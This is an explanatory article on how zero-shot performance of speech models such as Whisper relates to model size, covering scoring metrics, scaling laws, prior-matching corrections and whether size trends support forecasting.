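# Zero-shot ability and model size in speech models, and what the trend is worth for forecasting

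## What zero-shot performance and model size mean for speech models

A speech foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad speech or audio data and used for many tasks, such as transcribing, translating or classifying sounds. Its zero-shot performance is how well it does on a task, language or dataset from which it had no training examples. Its size is its number of adjustable weights, or parameters. Researchers often release a model family, a set of models of different sizes that share an architecture and a training method, and several groups have found that the larger members do better zero-shot. In *Investigating the Emergent Audio Classification Ability of ASR Foundation Models*, Ma, Liusie and colleagues (2023) suggested that automatic speech recognition (ASR) models may keep improving zero-shot as they grow. If so, a forecaster could estimate what a model can do from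 its size alone, before anyone has built it.

### How a recogniser turns audio into text

Much of the evidence comes from Whisper, a family of speech recognition models from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022).

Whisper works on 30 seconds of audio at a time. A fixed program first converts the sound into a spectrogram, a grid that records the strength of 80 frequency bands in short windows, with a new window every 10 milliseconds. The encoder, a stack of neural-network layers, turns this grid into a sequence of number lists, each representing a moment of sound in its context. The decoder, a second stack of the same depth, produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the encoder's output and the tokens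 so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. In the simplest procedure, the program appends the most likely token and repeats until the decoder produces an end marker. A few control tokens before the text name the language, choose between transcription and translation into English, and switch time stamps on or off.

If a recording contains the words "dogs eat meat", the decoder might give "dogs" a probability of 0.9, "eat" 0.8 after "dogs", and "meat" 0.5 after "dogs eat". The probability of the whole sentence is the product, 0.36. A researcher can also compute the probability of any other sentence for the same recording, even if nobody spoke it. Zero-shot tests on tasks other than transcription depend on this method.

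The parameters are the numbers by which the layers multiply their inputs. Training adjusts them, little by little, so that the correct next token gets a higher probability. Whisper comes in five sizes:

| Model | Layers in each stack | Width of each layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4 | 384 | 39 million |
| Base | 6 | 512 | 74 million |
| Small | 12 | 768 | 244 million |
| Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 769 million |
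| Large | 32 | 1,280 | 1,550 million |

The largest has about forty times as many parameters as the smallest.

### How researchers score the output

Word error rate (WER), the usual measure for transcription, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a recogniser transcribes the ten-word sentence "please send the red folder to my office before noon" as "please send a red folder to office before the noon". It has one wrong word ("a" for "the"), one missing word ("my") and one extra word ("the" before "noon"). Three errors over ten words make a WER of 30%.

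WER penalises a formatting difference as much as a misheard word. Radford and colleagues therefore wrote a program that standardises spelling and formatting before scoring, which cut WER by up to half on several datasets. They warn that such a program can favour the transcription style of the model it was developed alongside.

Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation done on characters, and it suits languages in which a small spelling slip would make a whole word count as wrong. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Meta project covering more than 1,600 languages, gives a German example from models that had no German in training. One model transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" as "vas komt als nekstes". Three of the four words are wrong, so the WER is 75%, but only five of the 22 characters (counting spaces) need correcting, so the CER is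 about 23%. Both rates can exceed 100% when a model adds a lot of text that nobody spoke. Whisper Small averaged a CER of 111.7% on one of the multilingual test sets in the same paper.

Translation is commonly scored with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, where higher is better. It measures how many of the single words and short word sequences in the output also occur in a reference translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Good translations can differ from the reference, so scores far below 100 are normal. For example, the 29.1 that Radford and colleagues reported for translation into English was a record on its test set at the time.

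When a model picks from a list, it is scored on accuracy, which means little unless compared with the accuracy of guessing. Random guessing is right 2% of the time with 50 equally common sounds, 12.5% with eight emotions, and 50% with two sentences. When some answers are more common than others, always guessing the most common one does better than random guessing. Ma and colleagues measured 64.0% accuracy for Whisper on a set of yes-or-no questions about audio clips, but "yes" was the right answer to 61.7% of them.

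### Four tests that share the name "zero-shot"

*A new dataset for a familiar task.* Speech datasets usually come with a training part and a test part. Radford and colleagues skipped the training parts and ran Whisper directly on the tests. They had trained Whisper to transcribe speech, but not on recordings from these sources. Such tests are useful because models that perform equally well on one dataset can differ widely on others. The second version of Whisper Large and a rival model trained on LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook recordings, both had a WER of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech speech. On thirteen other test sets, the rival averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%.

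Keren and colleagues withheld 32 languages from training and then tested their models on them. Two models that received only the test recording had average character error rates (CERs) of 26.3% and 31.0%. A third version, which also received ten transcribed recordings in the same language, had a CER of 14.4%. The paper calls this setting zero-shot too, although it labels it "few-shot" in one figure. The ten examples do not change the model's parameters, but they give it information about how the language is spelled, so the 14.4% does not measure the same ability as the 26.3%.

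Ma and colleagues tested whether Whisper could classify sounds, a task it had not been trained to do. For a recording of an emotional voice, they completed the sentence "The speaker is feeling …" with each candidate emotion, computed the decoder's probability for each version, and chose the most probable one.

*A choice between two spoken sentences.* This test is for speech language models, which learn to predict the next unit of speech as a text model predicts the next word. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2020), in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021*, built pairs of synthetic recordings such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat", and counted how often a model gave the grammatical one the higher probability. The same benchmark pairs real words with invented ones, "brick" with "blick". Its makers call the test zero-shot because nobody has to train a classifier on top of the model.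 That is a weaker sense than the others, since estimating how probable a stretch of speech is comes very close to the training task itself. *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models* (2023) extended the method to stories, with a right and a wrong ending for each. The pair tests are still in use, and *GSLM2* (2026) adds a filter that removes pairs whose difference disappears in speech. (In French, for instance, the correct "le garçon parle" and the incorrect "le garçon parlent" sound the same.)

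Success on one of these tests does not carry over to the others. Ma and colleagues also tried MMS, a recogniser from Meta with a billion parameters and training data in 1,107 languages. On eight sets of sound, emotion and music labels it averaged 9.7%, compared with 10.4% for guessing. They attribute this to MMS having to line up its output with the audio frame by frame, which makes no sense for a sentence that nobody in the recording spoke. Whisper was trained on no data in 20 of the 102 languages in Fleurs, a multilingual test set, and has no tokens to name them. This limits its accuracy at identifying the language to 80.4%, as Radford and colleagues point out, and making the model larger would not raise that limit.

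The clearest case is *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, in which Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained a family of four models, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, on the same data. From the smallest model to the largest, word error rate on a transcription test fell from 28.1% to 5.0%, but accuracy in choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical spoken sentences rose only from 50.1% to 52.4%, against 50% for guessing. The transcription scores alone would lead a reader to expect a much better grasp of grammar from the largest model than it has.

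### Size, data and compute

Size is one of three quantities that people run together when they say that a model has been "scaled up". Write *N* for the number of parameters, *D* for the number of training tokens the model processes, and *C* for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, use the standard approximation for models of this type:

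*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Performance can change a great deal while *N* stays the same. Radford and colleagues trained the 769-million-parameter Whisper on different amounts of their dataset. Its average WER in English was 30.5% with 3,405 hours of audio and 9.9% with the full 681,070 hours. OpenAI has also released three versions of Whisper Large with the same structure. The second was trained for 2.5 times as many passes over the data as the first, with some added techniques against overfitting. The third was trained on a new, larger dataset, most of it transcribed by the second version. On the eight label sets of Ma and colleagues, which none of the three had trained for, the raw accuracies were 28.2%, 30.0% and 19.6%.

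The formula also means that no experiment can vary model size while holding both data and compute fixed. Manakul and colleagues kept *D* at 500 billion tokens for all four models, so compute had to rise with size, about thirtyfold from the smallest to the largest. If they had kept compute equal, the larger models would have been trained on fewer tokens. Any measured effect of size therefore depends on how the experiment changes data and compute as size grows.

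### The basic scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to size, data or compute. The performance in question is usually the loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a test set. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Speech is not fully predictable, so even an ideal model has a loss above 0, and that minimum is the floor. With the data held fixed, the basic law for size is:

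loss = floor + *b* × *N*^(−*a*)

Here *b* and *a* are positive constants that researchers estimate from a set of trained models. Cuervo and Marxer use a fuller version, taken from work on text models, with a separate term for data:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the loss of an ideal model, the second term is the error from having only *N* parameters, and the third is the error from training on only *D* tokens. They trained more than 50 speech language models with 20 million to 823 million parameters and estimated *E* = 1.73, *A* = 13.9, α = 0.25, *B* = 39.8 and β = 0.24. Their whole speech collection holds 10.89 billion tokens, which makes the data term about 0.155. Models trained on one pass over the collection therefore have an effective loss floor of 1.73 + 0.155 = 1.885, however many parameters they have.

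The exponent of 0.25 makes the arithmetic easy, since 16 to the power 0.25 is 2. Each time size goes up sixteenfold, the distance to the floor halves:

| Parameters | Loss | Loss minus floor | Log of parameters | Log of loss minus floor | Log of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2.093 | 0.208 | 7.30 | −0.68 | 0.321 |
| 320 million | 1.989 | 0.104 | 8.51 | −0.98 | 0.299 |
| 5,120 million | 1.937 | 0.052 | 9.71 | −1.28 | 0.287 |

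In base-10 logarithms, *N* rises by 1.20 from each row to the next and loss − floor falls by 0.30, so the points lie on a straight line with a slope of −0.25. Taking logarithms of loss − floor = *b* × *N*^(−*a*) also gives the equation of a line, log(loss − floor) = log *b* − *a* × log *N*. The last column does not subtract the floor, so its values fall by 0.022 and then by 0.012, and the line flattens out. The bottom row extrapolates beyond the model sizes used in the fit, the largest of which was 823 million parameters.

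The law describes loss, but forecasters want to know about abilities. Cuervo and Marxer found that accuracy on sentence and story pairs tracked the loss closely until accuracy began to saturate, so up to that point loss could be used to predict accuracy in their models. But other measures don't always track loss. In *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026), which covers a different type of speech model with up to 16 billion parameters, the loss again followed a power law, but most measures of how good the generated speech sounds levelled off near the scores of real recordings and followed no scaling law.

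### The argument from size to forecast

The suggestion that larger speech models will keep getting better zero-shot is short to state, but it needs five premises:

1. Within a model family, larger models do better on tasks they were not trained for.
2. Size is the cause, and not data or training that changed along with it.
3. The same holds in other families and for other kinds of transfer, that is, other uses of what a model learned in training on something it was not trained for.
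4. The trend continues past the largest size that anyone has measured.
5. The sizes of future models can be foreseen.

Therefore, future zero-shot ability can be forecast from size.

Radford and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both report a size trend in Whisper, which is evidence for premise 1 in one family. Ma and colleagues then move straight to a cautious form of the conclusion, that larger recognisers "may exhibit improved zero-shot performance", but the argument could fail at the steps in between. The drop from the second to the third version of Whisper Large, at the same size, shows that training data can matter as much as a large step in size, which is a problem for premise 2 wherever data and size change together. The results of four tests do not move together, which complicates premise 3. Premise 4 requires a curve that can be trusted beyond its data, and the best-studied curves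 are for loss. Premise 5 is more about developers than models. A company with more compute can use it for more parameters, more data or longer training, and when OpenAI first improved Whisper Large, it chose longer training and kept the size at 1.55 billion parameters.

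## Whisper on sound, emotion and music labels it was never trained to give

The main evidence for premise 1 on tasks far from transcription is the set of scores by model size from Ma and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, who published their study of Whisper at the NAACL conference in 2024. They call Whisper's ability to classify sounds emergent, meaning only that nobody explicitly trained the model to do this.

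### From a sentence to a class

The method needs one sentence for each possible answer, such as "The speaker is feeling sad" and "The speaker is feeling happy". For each one, a program multiplies the probabilities that the decoder gives to the sentence's tokens, as in the "dogs eat meat" example.

The results are tiny, because nobody in the recording spoke any of the sentences, so only their relative sizes matter. Suppose the decoder gives 0.0010 to the "sad" sentence, 0.0008 to "happy" and 0.0002 to "angry". They add up to 0.0020, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. In general:

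P(class *k* | audio) = P(sentence *k* | audio) / sum of P(sentence *j* | audio) over all classes *j*

The answer is the class with the highest value, in this case "sad". Ma and colleagues used "This is an audio of … music" for genres, "In the audio, … people are speaking" for counting speakers, and "This is a sound of …" for everything else.

The method's weakness is that some words are probable whatever the recording contains. On one emotion dataset, Whisper large-v2 labelled most recordings "sad". On other datasets, "rain" and "train" came up far too often, and some classes never came up.

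### Prior matching, with an example

Prior matching corrects this by multiplying each class's probability by a weight, which is the same for every recording, and rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1. A search finds the weights that make each class's average probability over the test set equal its assumed share. Ma and colleagues always assumed equal shares, so with three classes each should average one third.

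Take three recordings, one sad, one happy and one angry:

| True emotion | Before (sad / happy / angry) | After (sad / happy / angry) |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | 0.750 / 0.125 / 0.125 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Happy | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.60 / 0.15 |
| Angry | 0.50 / 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.25 / 0.15 / 0.60 |
| Average | 0.583 / 0.208 / 0.208 | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 |

Before the correction, "sad" scores highest for all three recordings, so only one answer is right. The weights that even out the averages are 1 for "sad" and 3 for each of the other labels. For the happy recording, the weighted values are 0.50, 1.20 and 0.30, which add up to 2.00. Dividing each value by 2.00 gives the numbers on the right. After the correction, all three answers are right.

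The search doesn't use the true emotions, so it would find the same weights if all three speakers had been sad. The uncorrected answers would then all be right, and prior matching would make two of them wrong. The method also fails on a single recording, because giving each class an average of one third then makes all the classes equally probable.

For such cases Ma and colleagues tried a second correction, which needs no test recordings. They gave the model an input with no information in it, either all zeros or a clip of random noise, and divided each class's probability by the probability it got for that input. If the decoder gave "sad" 0.6 and the other two classes 0.2 each on silence, the weights would again be in the ratio 1 to 3 to 3. This works to the extent that the decoder's bias on an empty input resembles its bias on real recordings.

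### Scores on eight datasets

The test covered eight datasets. ESC-50 has 50 kinds of environmental sound, UrbanSound8K has 10 kinds of city sound, TUT2017 has 15 indoor and outdoor scenes, and Vocal Sound has six kinds of vocal noise. RAVDESS and CREMA-D contain voices expressing eight and six emotions, respectively. GTZAN has ten music genres, and LibriCount's clips are labeled with the number of people speaking, from none to ten. The datasets range in size from 1,000 clips (GTZAN) to 8,732 (UrbanSound8K).

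For comparison, Ma and colleagues give the scores of CLAP, which has one network for audio and one for text, trained to produce similar lists of numbers for a clip and its caption. CLAP classifies a clip by choosing the label sentence whose list is closest to the clip's. Its training data included labelled sound events and audio captions, so ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K are close to what it was trained on.

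These are the accuracies in per cent, with prior matching for the multilingual Whisper models:

| Dataset | Guessing | CLAP | Tiny | Base | Small | Medium | Large-v1 | Large-v2 | Large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | 2.0 | 82.6 | 14.1 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 57.5 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 33.8 |
| UrbanSound8K | 10.0 | 73.2 | 28.5 | 35.8 | 57.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 60.4 | 43.3 |
| TUT2017 | 6.7 | 29.6 | 11.7 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 25.2 | 28.3 | 26.0 | 22.3 |
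| Vocal Sound | 16.7 | 49.4 | 36.7 | 58.0 | 62.7 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 69.1 |
| RAVDESS | 12.5 | 16.0 | 17.6 | 18.1 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 31.3 |
| CREMA-D | 16.7 | 17.8 | 17.1 | 17.5 | 23.8 | 25.9 | 24.4 | 28.8 | 23.7 |
| GTZAN | 10.0 | 25.2 | 25.0 | 22.9 | 48.3 | 48.6 | 54.7 | 60.9 | 33.7 |
| LibriCount | 9.1 | 17.9 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 12.7 | 16.3 | 7.3 | 17.3 | 17.0 |
| Average | 10.4 | 39.0 | 19.8 | 24.9 | 37.2 | 44.1 | 45.5 | 48.2 | 34.3 |

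The average rises at every step from Tiny to Large-v2, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. OpenAI also released English-only versions of the four smaller models, and their averages rise too, from 21.1% to 27.4%, 34.1% and 38.7%. Premise 1 therefore holds for the averages in both families.

Results on individual datasets are less uniform. Accuracy improves at every step from Tiny to Large-v1 only on ESC-50, UrbanSound8K, Vocal Sound and RAVDESS, and on RAVDESS the last step adds 0.1 points. On CREMA-D, accuracy stays close to chance. On LibriCount, Medium reaches 16.3%, but Large-v1, with twice the parameters, falls to 7.3%, which is below chance. The English-only models show no trend on LibriCount (8.8%, 12.3%, 7.7% and 9.8%) and hardly any on CREMA-D (20.4%, 20.1%, 18.7% and 22.6%). The average is therefore of very little use for forecasting whether a larger Whisper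 could count speakers.

The size of the gain also depends on the correction. These are the averages over the eight datasets for the multilingual models:

| Correction | Tiny | Base | Small | Medium | Large-v1 | Large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 17.3 | 22.8 | 25.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 |
| Null input, zeros | 16.2 | 22.5 | 28.4 | 34.8 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Null input, noise | 13.6 | 17.9 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 30.7 | 35.8 |
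| Prior matching | 19.8 | 24.9 | 37.2 | 44.1 | 45.5 | 48.2 |

Scores rise steeply with model size in every row up to Small, which has 244 million parameters. Above that, the rows differ. With the all-zero input, the three largest models score the same. With the noise input, Small does better than Medium and about as well as Large-v1. The evidence for a size trend is therefore strong among the smaller models and weaker among the larger ones, where a forecast would start.

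### Whether prior matching leaves the test zero-shot

Prior matching uses no labels, so the test is still zero-shot in the sense that the model gets no training examples. But it uses the whole test set at once. *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes the standard zero-shot procedure as classifying each clip independently, and uses the term "transductive" for methods that use the unlabelled test set as a whole. A transductive score doesn't measure how well the model would classify the first clip a user gives it.

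The second input is the assumption that the classes are equally common. This was almost exactly true in the study because of how people assembled the eight datasets, five of which are exactly balanced and the other three nearly so. A street microphone will not pick up ten kinds of sound equally often. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and it matters in one of their results. On the yes-or-no questions about audio clips, where "yes" was the more common answer, prior matching lowered Whisper's accuracy from 64.0% to 61.1%.

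The correction raises Large-v2's average from 30.0% to 48.2%, which accounts for 18.2 of its 37.8 points above guessing. Whisper's 9.2-point lead over CLAP also depends on the correction, since no Whisper model reaches CLAP's 39.0% either without a correction or with a null input. Ma and colleagues give no prior-matched score for CLAP. *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification* cites work in which using the unlabelled test set raised the accuracy of image-text models, so CLAP might also have gained. Even with the correction, Whisper beats CLAP on only four of the eight datasets: voice sounds, both emotion sets and music.

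*AudioSetCaps* (2024) describes a newer audio-text model of the same general kind as CLAP. It classified 88.0% of ESC-50 and 76.6% of UrbanSound8K correctly, compared with 65.4% and 60.4% for Whisper large-v2.

The size trend is still visible in the uncorrected scores, but it is lower and less regular there and in the scores with a null input. These two sets of scores are the better basis for claims about what a model can do with one new recording.

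### How much the wording matters

Ma and colleagues tried nine wordings per dataset, all with large-v2 and prior matching. On RAVDESS, accuracy ranged from 20.7%, when the text was only the name of the emotion, to 41.7% with "The speaker is feeling …". Paraphrases were spread across that range, with "The person talking is filled with … feelings" at 39.7% and "The speaker is experiencing … emotions" at 20.8%. Combining all nine wordings gave 44.0%.

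The 21-point gap between the worst and best wording is almost as large as the 24-point gap between Tiny and Large-v2 on the same dataset. Every model in the size comparison was given the same set of sentences, and the wording test covered only one model, so it is unclear whether the smaller models would catch up if each had its best wording.

The paper also uses this test to argue that the ability is more than a by-product of transcription. On RAVDESS, full sentences did better on average than bare labels, even though a bare label looks more like a transcript. The other datasets weaken this argument. On five of the eight, a label in round or square brackets beat the default sentence, for example by 68.0% to 65.4% on ESC-50 and by 35.3% to 28.8% on CREMA-D. People who caption videos often write sounds this way, as in "(applause)", and OpenAI collected Whisper's training transcripts from the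 internet. So Whisper may have learned to transcribe some sounds directly, although nobody has checked this in its training data. An earlier public demo on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, already let visitors classify sounds with Whisper using labels such as "[laughing]". It was Jumon's *whisper-zero-shot-audio-classification*.

### Models of the same size with different scores

Premise 2 is that size causes the improvement. The multilingual models from Tiny to Large-v1 are a reasonable test of this because they share a training dataset, although the larger ones used more compute, as the formula for *C* requires. The last step, from 769 million to 1.55 billion parameters, raised the prior-matched average by 1.4 points. Large-v2 raised it by another 2.7 points at the same size as Large-v1, through longer training and techniques against overfitting. Plotting only Large-v2 as "the large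 model" therefore makes the gain from size look like 4.1 points, when about two thirds of it came from a different training run.

The English-only models are further evidence of this. Medium and its English-only version have the same number of parameters, but the multilingual model scores 44.1% and the English-only one 38.7%. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the multilingual model was trained on more data and was also trained to translate and identify languages. Most of the gap comes from a few datasets, especially music, where the multilingual model scores 48.6% and the English-only one 29.7%. At the two smallest sizes, the English-only versions score higher, by 1.3 points for Tiny and 2.5 for Base.

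#### The fall from large-v2 to large-v3

The largest change between models of the same size is the drop from large-v2 to large-v3, which both have 1.55 billion parameters. Large-v3 averages 34.3% with prior matching, below Small, and does worse than large-v2 on all eight datasets. The score falls from 65.4% to 33.8% on ESC-50 and from 60.9% to 33.7% on GTZAN. The drop also appears without any correction and with either null input.

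Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to training on pseudo-labels, which are transcripts made by a machine. Large-v2 had transcribed four million of the five million hours of audio that OpenAI used to train large-v3. The explanation is plausible, because a person who captions a video may write down applause or music, whereas a recogniser's output will mostly be speech. But they did not test it. That would require a second large-v3, trained in the same way without the pseudo-labelled audio, or a search of the training transcripts for sound descriptions.

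The pseudo-label explanation remains a hypothesis because the two models also differ in other ways that could have contributed. According to OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3* model card, the new version takes spectrograms with 128 frequency bands instead of 80 and has an additional token for Cantonese. The amount of training audio and the number of passes over it also changed.

Large-v3 is better than large-v2 at transcription, its intended task. Microsoft's *openai whisper large v3*, a catalogue page whose summary ChatGPT wrote from the model card, reports 10% to 20% fewer recognition errors in many languages. The developer optimised for transcription and made classification worse without changing the model's size. A forecast based on parameter count would have predicted no change in transcription or classification.

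#### MMS and turbo

Despite its billion parameters, Meta's recogniser MMS stays near chance even with a correction, averaging 10.0% and 11.5% with the null inputs and 10.5% with prior matching. The proposed explanation, frame-by-frame alignment, is plausible but untested, because MMS also differs from Whisper in its training data. Meta first trained it on 491,000 hours of audio without transcripts and then on 45,000 hours of New Testament readings, whose transcripts were unlikely to name a siren or a music genre.

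OpenAI's later model *Whisper large-v3-turbo* makes it less clear what to count as size. It is a version of large-v3 with 4 decoder layers instead of 32. Willison, in *Whisper large-v3-turbo model*, gives its size as 809 million parameters, close to Medium's 769 million. But Medium has 24 layers in each stack, whereas turbo combines a Large model's encoder with a decoder that has as few layers as Tiny's. In the other Whisper models both stacks grow together, so their scores cannot separate the effect of the encoder, which processes the sound, from that of the decoder, which scores the sentences. Turbo could help to separate them, but it came out after the study by Ma and colleagues.

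### Later tests with the same models

Chung and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Noisy Zero-shot Pseudolabels*, used zero-shot Whisper for a different purpose, to produce cheap labels for training other classifiers. Converted from error rates to accuracies, their scores can be set beside those of Ma and colleagues:

| Dataset | Model | Chung and Chen | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
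| UrbanSound8K | Tiny | 30.0 | 28.5 |
| UrbanSound8K | Base | 33.2 | 35.8 |
| UrbanSound8K | Medium | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| ESC-50 | Tiny | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| ESC-50 | Base | 38.5 | 25.7 |
| ESC-50 | Large-v2 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| GTZAN | Tiny | 21.5 | 25.0 |
| GTZAN | Base | 40.1 | 22.9 |
| GTZAN | Large-v2 | 49.9 | 60.9 |

The larger model is better on all three datasets. The two studies' numbers nearly match on UrbanSound8K, but for Base they are 13 points apart on ESC-50 and 17 on GTZAN. The test sets were not identical. Chung and Chen divided GTZAN into 10,000 items, while Ma and colleagues had 1,000 clips. The replication is also less independent than it looks, because Chung and Chen chose smaller models to get progressively worse labels.

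A broader test found no trend with model size. In *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2024) tested several models on ten tasks, including recognising accents, emotions, sarcasm and fake speech. They wrote each task as a multiple-choice question in the prompt, tried three wordings, and made no correction for bias. They scored the models by macro-F1, which balances wrong and missed answers for each class and then averages over the classes. Whisper Medium averaged 23.8%, its English-only version 26.4%, and large-v3 23.3%. SeamlessM4T, a family of translation models from Meta, scored 26.6% in its medium version and 14.1% in its second large version. They conclude that larger models do not always do better across tasks.

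That conclusion may be right, but this experiment could hardly have shown anything else. Random guessing would give an average macro-F1 of about 28% over the ten tasks if the classes were balanced. All the Whisper and SeamlessM4T scores are below that, as is the 27.6% of the study's best model, Qwen2-Audio. When every model performs at the level of guessing, their ranking is not evidence about the effect of size. The only large model in the Whisper comparison is also large-v3, which would be expected to trail Medium given the results of Ma and colleagues.

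The two studies disagree about whether Whisper can do such tasks at all. On emotion, *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) supports the view that it cannot. It trained a simple classifier on the output of Whisper's unmodified encoder, found that the encoder captured emotion poorly, and then trained the encoder further on emotional speech. For other sounds, the information is often there but the prompt does not bring it out. When Ma and colleagues adjusted large-v2 with labelled examples, adding trainable parameters equal to 0.06% of its size, its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 62.7% on TUT2017 and from 84.9% to 94.5% on Vocal Sound. A zero-shot score therefore measures how much of a model's information a particular prompt can bring out, and a low score at one size does not show that the model lacks the information.

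### Prompting Whisper for new speech tasks

Some months before the study by Ma and colleagues, *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Peng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested Whisper on three tasks that it was not trained for but that are closer to transcription. The tests changed only the control tokens and the text in front of the transcript.

The first was translation out of English. OpenAI had trained Whisper to translate only into English. When Peng and colleagues combined the translation token with the token for, say, German, the output was in English. They got German from an English recording by combining the transcription token with the German token and restricting the vocabulary to tokens common in German text. This raised the BLEU score from 0.4 to 18.1 for German, from 0.8 to 13.1 for French and from 8.8 to 12.8 for Russian. The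 best systems trained for the task scored 32.4, 23.1 and 20.0. In tests on Arabic, Mandarin, Catalan and German, the larger models generally did better, which is further evidence for premise 1.

The second task was speech that mixes Mandarin and English. Whisper expects one language token, and Peng and colleagues gave it two. On recordings from Singapore and Malaysia, this cut the error rate of Whisper Large from 45.3% to 36.9%, and Large with two tokens beat every other combination of model and prompt. It still made about twice as many errors as trained systems on the two test sets from that collection. On a second collection, it beat the best trained system, with an error rate of 20.9% against 25.0%. *Adapting OpenAI's Whisper for Speech Recognition on Code-Switch Mandarin-English SEAME and ASRU2019* (2023), by other researchers, tested such prompts on Whisper Small. The choice of prompt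 changed the results considerably, but no prompt made Small as accurate as models trained on the data. Peng and colleagues' scores are not purely zero-shot either, because they chose the order of the tokens and a confidence threshold using labelled validation data.

The third task runs against the size trend. Peng and colleagues gave Whisper a list of objects that another model had recognised in a video, as a hint for transcribing the speech. The hints helped all four English-only models and the three smallest multilingual ones, but made multilingual Medium, Large and Large-v2 worse. With hints, the English-only Medium reached a word error rate of 7.6%, compared with 8.0% for Large without them. Peng and colleagues could not tell whether size or multilingual training caused this, because OpenAI never released an English-only Large. They lean towards multilingual training, since the hints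 helped the English-only Medium but hurt the multilingual Medium, which is the same size.

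## Speech recognition and translation from 39 million to 18 billion parameters

Speech recognisers learn transcription, and often translation, directly from their training data. Researchers have tested these skills across a far wider range of model sizes than they have sound classification, up to a model almost twelve times as large as Whisper Large. They have also tested some of the same model families on languages and kinds of speech missing from the training data, where the gains from size are much less regular.

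### What Whisper gained from size and from data

Radford and colleagues compared the Whisper sizes on four tasks, using datasets they left out of training. Average scores for transcription in many languages, translation into English and language identification kept improving up to the largest model, although the curves for individual datasets and languages were more uneven. English transcription improved with size at first and then levelled off.

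According to Whisper's developers, English scores levelled off because the larger models were close to the best score anyone could get. They sent 25 recordings to professional transcription services, and the services that used only human transcribers beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point. If 25 recordings are enough to judge by, the tests left little room for improvement, so the flat curve does not show that larger models had stopped learning.

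Size also affected whether training on one task helped with another. Radford and colleagues compared English-only models with models trained on all languages and tasks, adjusting for the fact that the second group spent only 65% of its compute on English transcription. The English-only models transcribed English better at small sizes, but the jointly trained models did better at the largest sizes. The ranking on sound, emotion and music labels also reverses this way as size increases.

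The full results for the Medium model, which Radford and colleagues trained on six amounts of audio, separate data from size:

| Hours of audio | English WER (%) | Multilingual WER (%) | Translation into English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 | 0.2 |
| 6,811 | 19.6 | 72.7 | 1.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 | 7.9 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 | 45.0 | 13.9 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 | 19.2 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 | 24.8 |

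In the first five rows of the multilingual column, WER closely follows a power law, falling by about a fifth with each doubling of the data. The last row has 12.5 times as much audio as the fifth, or about 3.6 doublings. Extrapolating from the first five rows, which end at 54,486 hours, would give a WER of about 16%, 13 percentage points below the actual 29.2%.

Radford and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the slowdown. Adding data may have been close to yielding no further improvement, or the models may have been too small and trained too briefly to use all of it. They could not decide between these explanations because they had varied the amount of data at only one model size.

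### When a larger model needs more data

Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2021) varied both model size and the amount of training data in *Scaling ASR Improves Zero and Few Shot Learning*. At Facebook, they trained English recognisers with encoders of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters on 13,000, 130,000 and 1.3 million hours of speech. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters raised the average word error rate by a relative 7.3% with the smallest dataset and 2.2% with the middle one, but lowered it by 4.0% with the largest.

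The benefit of more data also grew with model size. Ten times as much audio, from 130,000 to 1.3 million hours, cut the error rate of the 100-million-parameter model by 0.01%, that of the 1-billion model by 1.7% and that of the 10-billion model by 8.5%. This favours the second explanation of Whisper's slowdown, that a model of fixed size runs out of capacity. The evidence is indirect, because these models had a different design from Whisper and transcribed only English.

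The gain from the last tenfold increase in size was still small. Xiao and colleagues also tried encoders of up to 40 billion parameters in a "mixture of experts" design, in which each input passes through only part of the network, and saw no improvement. They cite another group's earlier multilingual recogniser, whose 10-billion-parameter version improved on its 1-billion version by less than 0.5%.

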